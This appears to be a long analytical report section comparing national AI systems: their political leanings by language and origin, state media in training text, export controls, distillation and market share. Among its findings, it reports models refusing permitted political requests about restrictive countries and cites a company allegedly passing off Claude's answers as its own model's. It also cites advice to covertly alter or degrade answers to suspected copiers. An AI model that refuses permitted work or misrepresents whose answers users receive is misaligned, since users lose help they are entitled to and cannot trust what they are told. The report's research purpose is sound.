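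Barmettler found similar agreement on ordinary policy. On the Smartvote questions, 66 models from five countries clustered narrowly to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre. Leading models from different developers agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party did. Country of origin did not predict a model's position (p = 0.872). If origin made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 87% of the time. The test could still have missed a small effect, and Barmettler asked the questions only in German.

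The models differed more in the referendums. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 98% of the time, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so 60% of the time and voted yes on three of the 48 proposals. Grok and Mistral's model rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have had a general bias against change. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it sided with in the referendums.

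GPT-5.4 and Grok are both American, so nationality cannot explain some of the widest differences in voting. Eight usable models were too few for Barmettler to measure a national difference in voting with any confidence. GPT-5.4 may also have remembered some referendum results. Even so, the referendums are a reason not to assume that two models with similar survey answers would govern alike.

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how models view democracy and dictatorship than the morals surveys or Swiss policy questions, which don't deal directly with that choice. It asked eight models 39 questions about the leaders of nearly 200 countries, including whether they approved of the leader and whether the leader could get things done. Scores ran from −1 for complete disapproval to +1 for complete approval.

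In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones on average. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave democratic leaders 0.20 and authoritarian leaders 0.02, a slightly wider gap than that of the American GPT-4o, which gave them 0.12 and −0.03. This is surprising if one expects Chinese models to defend one-party rule everywhere. But a model can rate elected leaders favourably without saying that China should hold elections, and it could favour a democratic leader for reasons unrelated to how that leader came to power.

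### The language of the question

Chinese models can look more like American ones in English-language tests than they do to Chinese users. Lim and Röttger found that 11.0% of DeepSeek's English texts on China-related issues were wholly critical, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 11.9%. In Chinese, DeepSeek's wholly critical share fell to 3.6%, while its wholly favourable share rose from 10.9% to 30.2%.

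American models also change with language. GPT-4o-mini wrote wholly favourable texts on the same issues 6.0% of the time in English and 22.1% of the time in Chinese. When Lim and Röttger asked it to write about Xi Jinping's approach to governance, it produced mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, language made slightly more difference than the developer's country.

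Guey and colleagues also found the two effects about equal. All eleven of their models moved toward China when tested in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points. To check whether any foreign language would do this, they repeated the test in Portuguese, and the shift was only about one-seventh as large. Mandarin in particular seems to matter, most likely because of the text that models learn from, including state media.

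The language of the prompt also affects the attitudes to government that models express. For six of the eight models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested, the gap between ratings of democratic and authoritarian leaders narrowed in Mandarin. The researchers also gave the models a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes, with statements such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Llama, an American model, scored highest when prompted in Mandarin.

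Bladon and Bent found a less consistent pattern. Five of the seven assistants they tested favoured China more when prompted in Chinese, but the average shift was not clearly larger than in the corresponding base models. Qwen, which favoured China strongly in English, did so less in Chinese. Bladon and Bent tested much smaller models than most of those in the other studies and asked about disputes between pairs of countries, so the results may not be comparable.

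If the language of a question affects a model's answers about as much as the model's country of origin, the number of national systems is a poor measure of how much political variety people encounter. Even if everyone used one American model, Chinese speakers and English speakers would probably get different answers about Taiwan. A Brazilian who switched from an American model to a Chinese one, but kept asking in Portuguese, might notice less change than one would expect from the makers' nationalities.

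### Whether the findings fit together

Models may split over subjects that matter to their home governments but agree on general morals, which would reconcile the evidence. The best support comes from a smaller test by Guey and colleagues, which used the same models and method as their work on geopolitics. They asked about cultural values, including whether tradition matters more than individual autonomy. All eleven models leaned toward autonomy, including the five Chinese models that leaned toward China on geopolitics. Pan and Xu's results also fit, since the difference in refusals shrank on less sensitive questions.

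Bladon and Bent's results complicate this explanation. Their tests left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, yet Qwen still favoured China strongly, and about as much in routine disputes over airspace or trade as in more charged ones over sovereignty or nuclear programmes. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. A list of forbidden subjects could not produce that preference, so at least in Qwen's case, the difference seems to include a general tendency to favour one side in international disputes.

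Models from elsewhere may differ on general values as well. Buyl and colleagues found the clearest regional gap between models made in Arab countries and all the others. The Arab models were less favourable to political figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. Haslett and colleagues tested only American and Chinese models, and Barmettler's five countries included neither Russia nor any Arab country. The agreement they found may therefore hold among leading American and Chinese models but not across all national systems.

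American and Chinese systems probably differ in political values, but within a limited range. Even two systems that agree on personal morals could still enforce very different political orders. A model can give the same answers about divorce as an American would and still refuse to discuss a Chinese dissident. If a government used that model to read petitions or police reports, its treatment of dissidents would matter far more than its answers about divorce.

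The difference is also less useful for pluralism than it first appears. Much of it is silence about one government's critics and support for that government's territorial claims, neither of which gives people elsewhere a political idea they might adopt. A Chinese model that answers moral questions like an American and avoids political ones may help preserve Communist Party rule, but it does much less to preserve Chinese traditions of political thought. Silence also does not meet the more demanding standard that Buyl and colleagues suggest, drawing on the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, in which opposing ideologies compete openly and no one claims to be neutral.

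### If post-training makes the difference

Bladon and Bent found that Qwen acquired its preference for China in post-training. Its score rose from −0.15 to +2.91 on their log-odds scale, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The scores of all three Western models fell, by between 0.72 and 2.04.

The evidence for a general national effect is weaker. Three of the four Chinese models moved toward China, but Yi, from the company 01.AI, moved slightly away. Overall, six of the seven models moved toward their maker's side, but with so few models, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, while BaiChuan's and Zhipu's models finished close to neutral.

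Even Qwen's preference depended partly on how Bladon and Bent asked. When they let it explain its reasoning first, its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1. They also cannot say which part of post-training caused the change, or whether Alibaba intended it. A company that trained its model to sound helpful to Chinese customers might produce a national preference without intending to.

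Still, if post-training creates the difference, a developer can change it without building a new model. This makes variety easier to create, since even a university or a group of exiles with enough skill and computing power can give an open-weight model a different political outlook.

It also makes variety easy to remove, especially when a regulator can give orders to developers. The Chinese authorities ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. According to the official account that Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content. A model's behaviour can also change after release. Lim and Röttger note that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later began refusing them.

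A measured difference between two national systems therefore reflects current decisions by companies and governments. It does not show that the difference would survive a change of government, a foreign takeover or a company's wish to sell abroad. Qwen's pro-China answers could disappear in its next version if Alibaba decided that foreign customers disliked them. An American president could extend the demand for neutrality to more models, and would then have great influence over what counts as neutral.

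The same flexibility offers some protection against lock-in. A society whose models express its current values is not bound to those values as long as people who disagree can obtain, alter and use a model. The danger comes when one authority controls all the post-training that matters, because it can then quickly give every system the same values. How many organisations control post-training, and whether a single government can overrule them, matters more than how much their models differ today.

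Changing a model's outlook may not be as easy as this suggests. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference on one version of the question was still about 4 to 1, down from about 22 to 1. New post-training can change a model much more than instructions can, so Alibaba might still be able to remove the preference. Leanings that come from the original training text would be harder to change.

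### A measuring procedure

Someone who wants to know whether two countries' systems really differ could proceed as follows.

1. Decide which values to compare. Attitudes to the home government, beliefs about how anyone should win and use power, and personal morals need separate questions. It is a common mistake to test only one of these and conclude that models share "values" in general. Some questions should concern disputes in which neither country has a stake.

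2. Test several current models from each country and, where possible, more than one from each developer. Otherwise a difference between two companies can look like a difference between two nations.

3. Ask every model in every language, and add a language that belongs to neither side. Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English mixes the effects of language and origin.

4. Write each question in two opposite forms, vary the wording and the order of the options, and repeat it. Without this, a model that agrees with everything will seem to have strong opinions.

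5. Use several kinds of task, including a survey, a piece of ordinary writing and a decision on a concrete proposal. If a government plans to use the model for official work, test it on that work, for example by asking it to summarise reports of a protest. Survey answers alone may not predict what it will do.

6. Record refusals, false answers and balanced answers separately. Guey and colleagues scored refusals as neutral, and the model from the Chinese company ByteDance avoided taking a side 58% of the time. When they counted only the answers it gave, it leaned toward China by −1.70, far more than its overall score suggested. The test should also include the public app, which may have filters that the developers' interface lacks.

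7. Compare the gap between countries with the differences inside each country, and count models instead of answers. Guey and colleagues collected 19,712 responses, but these came from only eleven models, and asking the same eleven more questions would not make them more representative. If a small study finds no gap, a gap may still exist.

8. Repeat the test after each major release and, where the developer has published the base model, test that as well. A large change between the base model and the assistant means that the developer could probably reverse much of the difference.

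## Checking whether the systems are independent of one another

Two AI systems can give different answers and still rely on the same supplier, training text or parent model. One event could then change or disable both. As the insurance calculation showed, a common cause removes most of the protection that several systems offer. To judge how independent national systems are, one can look at what countries share at each stage of a model's production, from the chips to the finished assistant. Sharing can carry values across borders and let one country cut off another's access.

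A country can face one of these dangers without the other. A country that rents a foreign model can lose access to it overnight. If it downloads the model's parameters instead, the supplier cannot take them back, but the country keeps whatever political leanings they contain.

### Chips and rented models

Few countries can make the chips that train large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Even a project that aims for independence may spend most of its money on imported hardware. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the South Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones. It has set aside 3.9 trillion won (83%) for 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest for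 training data.

Chips carry almost no political values, since the same processor can train a model to praise the Chinese Communist Party or to mock it. But a seller can exert influence by attaching conditions to sales or refusing to sell. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Such restrictions work slowly because chips already in the country keep running. They mainly limit how many people can use a model and how powerful the next one will be. Relying on the same factories also exposes developers to the same disruptions. A war over Taiwan could stop supplies to American, European and Korean developers at the same time.

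A government can cut off a rented model much faster. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the first known case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had told it to suspend access for foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models, which it had released only that week, for everyone, without trying to sort its customers by nationality. Its older models stayed available. Officials had reportedly found ways around the two models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

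The interruption lasted less than three weeks. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them. The dispute concerned cybersecurity, not political values. But a foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it without warning, and its only option would have been to switch to another model.

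### State media in the training text

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, and many start from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Systems from rival countries can therefore learn from the same pages, including pages that repeat what a government wrote. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to examine whether a government that controls its press also influences AI models it neither owns nor regulates.

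They first searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of training text that comes from Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, which is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official websites would not remove most of them.

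Makers of commercial models do not publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested indirectly whether it includes state media text. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave the first ten words to several GPT and Claude models, and recorded how often the models supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages, so the state media phrases were probably in their training text.

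Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data included little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version the same standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original did almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese, where 50% would have meant no change.

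All three kinds of text shifted the model's answers in the same direction, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. When Waight and colleagues asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered that it was. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. Answers also shifted in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese.

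If commercial models have absorbed the same material, they should speak more favourably of China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each was originally in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, but saw no difference on subjects unrelated to China. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o's and 88.2% for Claude Opus's. Questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites showed the same pattern.

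The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably the models described its government in the local language compared with English. For countries with a free press, there was little difference, and some models were slightly more critical in the local language.

The international pattern is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations. The Llama experiment is the best evidence of cause because they controlled the text, but it is also the least like commercial training. They concentrated the scripted articles at the end of training, whereas in commercial training such articles are scattered among trillions of other words. Most of the models are now old, although the researchers repeated the memory test, the language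 comparison and the 37-country study with newer ones.

If they are right, a government can influence rival systems without controlling the companies that make them. The effect is probably greatest where a single state controls most of the text in a language. A foreign model might give people under a closed government access to other political views, but if they question it in their own language, its answers may partly repeat their government's newspapers.

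Publishers cannot take back text that developers have already copied, but they can refuse to supply more. Waight and colleagues note that independent newspapers have begun to do so. The New York Times is suing AI companies, and other newspapers charge readers for access, while state media usually remain free. Each newspaper has good reasons for this, but together they could increase the share of government writing in future models' training data.

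### Whether the text or the post-training matters more

These results can be reconciled with Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen acquired its preference for China in post-training. Bladon and Bent tested disputes between countries, while Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders, institutions and political system, which Chinese state media constantly write about. A model could learn from that text to praise the Party without learning to take China's side in a dispute over an airspace violation.

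The experiments also changed different parts of training. Waight and colleagues varied the text and kept the post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent had no control over the text, so neither experiment can show whether text or post-training has the larger influence. The Llama experiment shows that the effect of text can survive ordinary post-training, at least when the post-training is in English and isn't designed to remove that effect. Bladon and Bent's tests in Chinese are consistent with this, because post-training did not clearly add to the effect of the language.

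The training text probably gives a model somewhat different leanings in different languages, some of which post-training then strengthens, hides or reverses. A better test would start with two base models that differ only in how much state media their training data contains. Researchers would give one copy of each model Chinese post-training and another copy American post-training, then ask all four assistants about Chinese politics and disputes between countries.

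A country that adapts a foreign model should post-train and test it in the national language, because English post-training did not remove what Llama had learned in Chinese.

### Refusals that follow another country's laws

Restrictions on speech may also spread from one country into models made elsewhere. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, a body of independent experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six companies. It compared requests about five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with requests about five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The Board sent every request in English from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking.

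When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the time for the restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, declined to criticise the King of Thailand, citing the country's law against insulting the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump. It made one of those refusals on the grounds that it could not make a flyer about any political leader.

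| Model | Developer's country | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

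DeepSeek's two models and two of the American ones had almost the same gap, 26 to 30 percentage points. So in this test, asking a rival country's model would often have made little difference. The results for GPT-5.2 and Grok show that the gap is avoidable and that American companies differ from one another as much as they do from DeepSeek.

The figures for individual models need some caution. In the report's text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, but in the separate breakdown for Taiwan its refusal rate is 25%. Several other models have similar discrepancies. The overall result also depends on two kinds of request and ten places that the Board picked by hand. Taiwan did not fit the pattern, because it has a free press but had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

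The Board cannot say why the models behaved like this. They may have learned caution from their training text or in post-training, or their makers may have restricted them deliberately. Some refusals mentioned the danger to protesters, which is a reasonable concern in Cambodia and less so in Britain, but even a well-meant refusal doesn't help an exile who wants a flyer. On some direct questions, models were less likely to say that users should support repressive governments, which does not look like sympathy for those governments, but they were also less likely to recommend protesting against them.

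### Research methods

Developers in every country use much the same methods. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and most developers post-train them in similar ways. These methods don't favour any political doctrine, but a flaw in one of them would affect every system built with it.

Nobody can withdraw a published method, though companies can keep new ones secret. A more recent dependence comes from using another company's AI for research. American agencies say that the Chinese developer MiniMax wrote and checked its own software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and study new model designs. If those claims are true, blocking access to Claude would slow Chinese research as well as Chinese products. Any errors that Claude tends to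 make in code could also spread to the systems its users build. This dependence will grow as AI does more of the work on new AI systems.

### Building on another country's model

A government can get a capable model quickly and cheaply by starting from one that a foreign company has published. Chinese models are a popular choice. *K2-V2* (2025), an announcement from MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university that makes a competing model, says that open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi have become "the grassroots engine of modern AI".

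Singapore, for example, builds a national language model on a foreign one. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, called SEA-LION one of the country's two national language models, under a programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars. In November 2025 its developers switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen (TechNode, *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen*, 2025). Alibaba had trained the Qwen model on 36 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. The new version of SEA-LION was then trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% of that amount. According to China Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, Alibaba also gave technical support for the post-training, while the Singaporean team selected regional data and tested the results.

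AI Singapore also built a later version of SEA-LION on Qwen. According to its model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the developers post-trained Qwen3.6-27B in English and Southeast Asian languages and kept Qwen's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

Singapore may have changed much of how the model answers questions about Southeast Asia. But leanings from the original training are harder to remove, and if the team started from a version that Alibaba had already turned into an assistant, the model may also have inherited some of Alibaba's post-training. Singapore is less vulnerable to being cut off, because Alibaba cannot delete copies that others have downloaded, and SEA-LION's move away from Meta shows that a national project can switch to another developer's base model. The worst Alibaba could easily do is stop publishing new versions, which would leave Singapore with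 an ageing model until it found another.

South Korea has applied a stricter idea of independence. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for state support to build a national model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, which had scored well on performance and ease of use, because its model contained a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder converts images into signals that a language model can process. Naver had used the encoder's trained weights (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* quotes the vice minister responsible, who said that retraining from scratch was "the minimum condition for independence".

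Critics replied that developers everywhere reuse such parts, and some doubted that an American encoder would have caused the same trouble. Naver said it could replace the encoder with its own at any time. But it decided not to object or reapply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

The government's concern about licences was reasonable, since a foreign owner might change the terms for using its software. The rule makes less sense as a protection for Korean values, because an encoder that recognises shapes and objects probably carries much less political content than the training text does. The rule also does not address Korea's dependence on Nvidia, which could harm the project more than losing an encoder that Naver could replace.

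### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a foreign model without having its parameters. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

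By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies, and its figures were far larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and more than 12.1 million in fourteen days of July to DeepSeek. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the results to post-train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

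If each of Alibaba's exchanges held 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the data used to train the Qwen model behind the 2025 version of SEA-LION. That amount would hardly matter in the original training, but developers use such material in post-training, where much smaller amounts can change how a model behaves. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Singapore's national model may derive from both Chinese and American models, because its later version was built on a Qwen 3.6 model. It is not publicly known whether that Qwen model was trained on Claude's outputs.

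Moonshot allegedly went further. Anthropic says that over ten days the company secretly forwarded about 300,000 questions from its customers to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Those customers would have read an American system's answers thinking they came from a Chinese one.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the broader claim that distillation is the core of the accused companies' strategy, but does not say how much of any model came from it. Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

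All these figures come from American companies that compete with the accused, or from the US government, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures. It also repeats a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data, which would be copying in the other direction. Anthropic's account is specific enough that large-scale distillation has probably taken place, but how much it contributed to the success of Chinese models is unknown.

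It is also uncertain how many of a model's values distillation transfers. The accused companies mostly wanted reasoning and programming skills. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, which implies that skills transfer more easily than rules about their use. A model may still pick up how Claude weighs moral questions if its developer trains it on enough of Claude's answers to them.

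American companies could use this connection to influence rival systems, as well as close it. The agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can switch suspected users to a weaker model without telling them. Both measures are meant to make copying less useful. But a company that can slip errors into a rival's training data could also slip in political opinions, and the rival might not notice.

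### Whether models are becoming more alike

Distillation and shared text should make models more similar. That would fit their agreement on morals and ordinary policy in the survey tests, and the similar refusals by Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek in the Oversight Board's test. Distillation could explain why Chinese models sound American on moral questions, but so could English-language web pages that both Chinese and American developers used.

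These results show that models are alike, but not that they are becoming more alike. The Board, for instance, tested all its models in March 2026, so its results can't show change over time. To measure change, a researcher could put the same questions to successive versions of Qwen, Claude and a model whose makers avoid foreign outputs. If distillation is making models more alike, Qwen should move toward Claude faster than the other model does. Qwen might do this on morals and everyday advice but stay far from Claude on Taiwan, because Alibaba can add its own answers on Taiwan in post-training, after any distillation.

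### Signs of separate development

Some countries are reducing their dependence. The first K2 Think, which MBZUAI released in 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In January 2026 the university replaced it with K2 Think V2, which is built on the university's own base model (MBZUAI, 2026). The announcement, *K2 Think V2*, describes the new system as "fully sovereign in its construction". This is a reasonable claim about the model's parameters, but one of the university's launch partners was Cerebras, an American chip company.

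South Korea's contest has also continued without Naver. In August 2026 the government kept teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and dropped the startup Motif despite its strong results on international tests, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The government expects to name two finalists in February. The separate $3.5 billion project starts a month later, and Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports doubts about how the government will divide the work between the contest and the project.

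American restrictions give other countries a reason to build their own chips and models. Chip controls have encouraged China to develop its own processors, such as Huawei's Ascend series, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 was a warning to anyone who rents a foreign model. A country that trains its own model avoids the risk of inheriting something unwanted in a foreign model's parameters. But its model still learns from the same web as other models, and a rule that only forbids foreign weights would not stop a team from training on text that a foreign model had written.

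Developers' choices also make systems with common origins behave differently. DeepSeek refuses questions about Chinese politics that GPT and Llama answer, although all three probably learned from many of the same web pages. Common origins therefore do not force models into the same politics, but they do make it easier for one flaw, one government's propaganda or one supplier's decision to affect several countries at once.

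### Grading a national system

The following checks show how much a national system depends on others.

1. Find out whose model answers the user. If the service stops working whenever a foreign company's service fails, it is probably forwarding the questions.
2. Ask which parameters the developers started from, and include parts such as image encoders. Developers who publish their data and intermediate versions make this possible to verify.
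3. Ask how much of the training data other companies' models wrote, and which models they were.
4. Ask where the chips come from and how long the project could continue if deliveries stopped.
5. Check how much of the text in the national language repeats state media, whether the state is the country's own or a foreign one. This does not change the grade, because even a country with its own chips and parameters can learn from other governments' writing.

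The system's grade is the lowest row of the table that describes it.

| Grade | What the country controls | What a foreign supplier could still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate | Chips, parameters and post-training, with no large-scale use of foreign models' answers | Influence the system through text on the web | None of the systems described above |
| Own model on foreign chips | Parameters and post-training | Delay or prevent the next version | K2 Think V2, by its makers' account |
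| Own model with foreign parts or training answers | Most parameters and the final post-training | Pass on errors or leanings, change a licence, block further copying | Naver's entry in the Korean contest; Qwen, if the accusations of distillation are true |
| Adapted foreign model | Later training, filters and instructions | Leave leanings in the original parameters, stop publishing new versions | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5 |
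| Relabelled foreign model | The name, and perhaps filters and instructions | Change the answers or end the service at any time | Kimi, for the questions that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude |

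## Whether the market leaves room for several national systems

A country can control an AI system that few people use. If Koreans ignored a Korean model and asked ChatGPT for advice, the Korean model would do little to preserve Korean political values. A national system therefore needs customers, or a government willing to fund it without them. Current prices and download figures suggest that the market has room for many adapted versions of a few models, but much less for models that countries train from scratch.

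### Why a few suppliers might win

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose it costs $1 billion. A company with 500 million users has to recover $2 from each, while a national developer with 10 million users has to recover $100. The smaller developer must charge more or train a weaker model, unless its government covers the loss.

Running the model also takes data centres, and the largest companies are building them far faster than any national programme. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings.

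Many people never choose an AI system. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Google puts Gemini on Android phones. Brookings expects such market positions to become harder to challenge as customers' data builds up in one company's system and their staff learn its tools. Even Mistral, Europe's leading developer, partly relies on an American company to reach customers. It distributes Mistral Large, its most ambitious commercial model, through Microsoft's cloud, according to Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?*.

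Users also help a company improve its models, because their complaints and corrections show where a model fails. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on relations with China, describes a similar loop for Chinese open-weight models, in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Alibaba does not see the conversations of people who run its Qwen models on their own computers, so its gains probably come more from the tools and adapted versions that outside programmers make. Once enough software is built for Qwen, a programmer has a reason to choose it even if another model is slightly better.

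### What makes it easier to switch

Companies that buy AI for separate tasks can often change suppliers by changing a setting. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, describes "model routing", in which software sends difficult reasoning to an expensive model and simple tasks to a cheap one. It cites analysts at the bank UBS, who found in June 2026 that about 60% of businesses had limited their AI spending in some way. Routing helps less when an assistant works with years of a ministry's emails and officials have organised their work around that assistant.

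Open weights make it even easier to leave a provider. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers or through any hosting company, and nobody has to pay to train the model again. But this also removes much of the reason to develop a different one. Brookings points out that cheap Chinese models that nearly match the best ones weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

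Smaller developers can still find markets with some protection from larger competitors. India's EKA-1 focuses on Indian languages, which foreign companies have had less reason to serve well, although they could enter that market if it became profitable. Governments can also favour a domestic model when they buy for schools, courts and offices. The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 that would add criteria other than price to such purchases, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases.

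Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks the AI market may become multipolar, though it calls its conclusions speculative. It expects military spending and worries about foreign suppliers to help smaller developers grow. It adds that a fall in the value of AI companies could shift attention from the most expensive models to cheap open ones. But military spending can build a strong drone industry without giving citizens a different source of political opinions, and a market crash would also hurt small developers that depend on investors.

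Whether the market leaves room for several national systems depends largely on the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a country loses little by using its own adapted model. If it is large and progress is fast, the result is what the paper calls "Chokepoint World", where one company or a small group has systems that others cannot copy and the United States has reason to restrict access to them. A government that kept a weaker national model in that world would put its businesses and army at a growing disadvantage.

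### Downloads, prices and scores

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covers a wider range of models but counts only downloads in each model's first year. The European figure in the last row is the total for Britain, Germany, Switzerland, France and Spain.

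| Measure | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the tracked language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 163 million |
| Share of new versions adapted from those models, February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | 4% |
| Share of all downloads in 2025, models in their first year | 44.2% | 27.9% | about 6% |

The share of new adapted versions based on European models has fallen steeply from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were popular. Hugging Face (2026) also puts China first in downloads over the past year, with 41%, and DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* puts the American share at 36.5%.

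Most of the Chinese lead comes from one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. By late 2026 developers had made more than 170,000 adapted versions of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Alibaba claims over 300,000 (Business Standard, *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*), probably because the two sources define a version differently.

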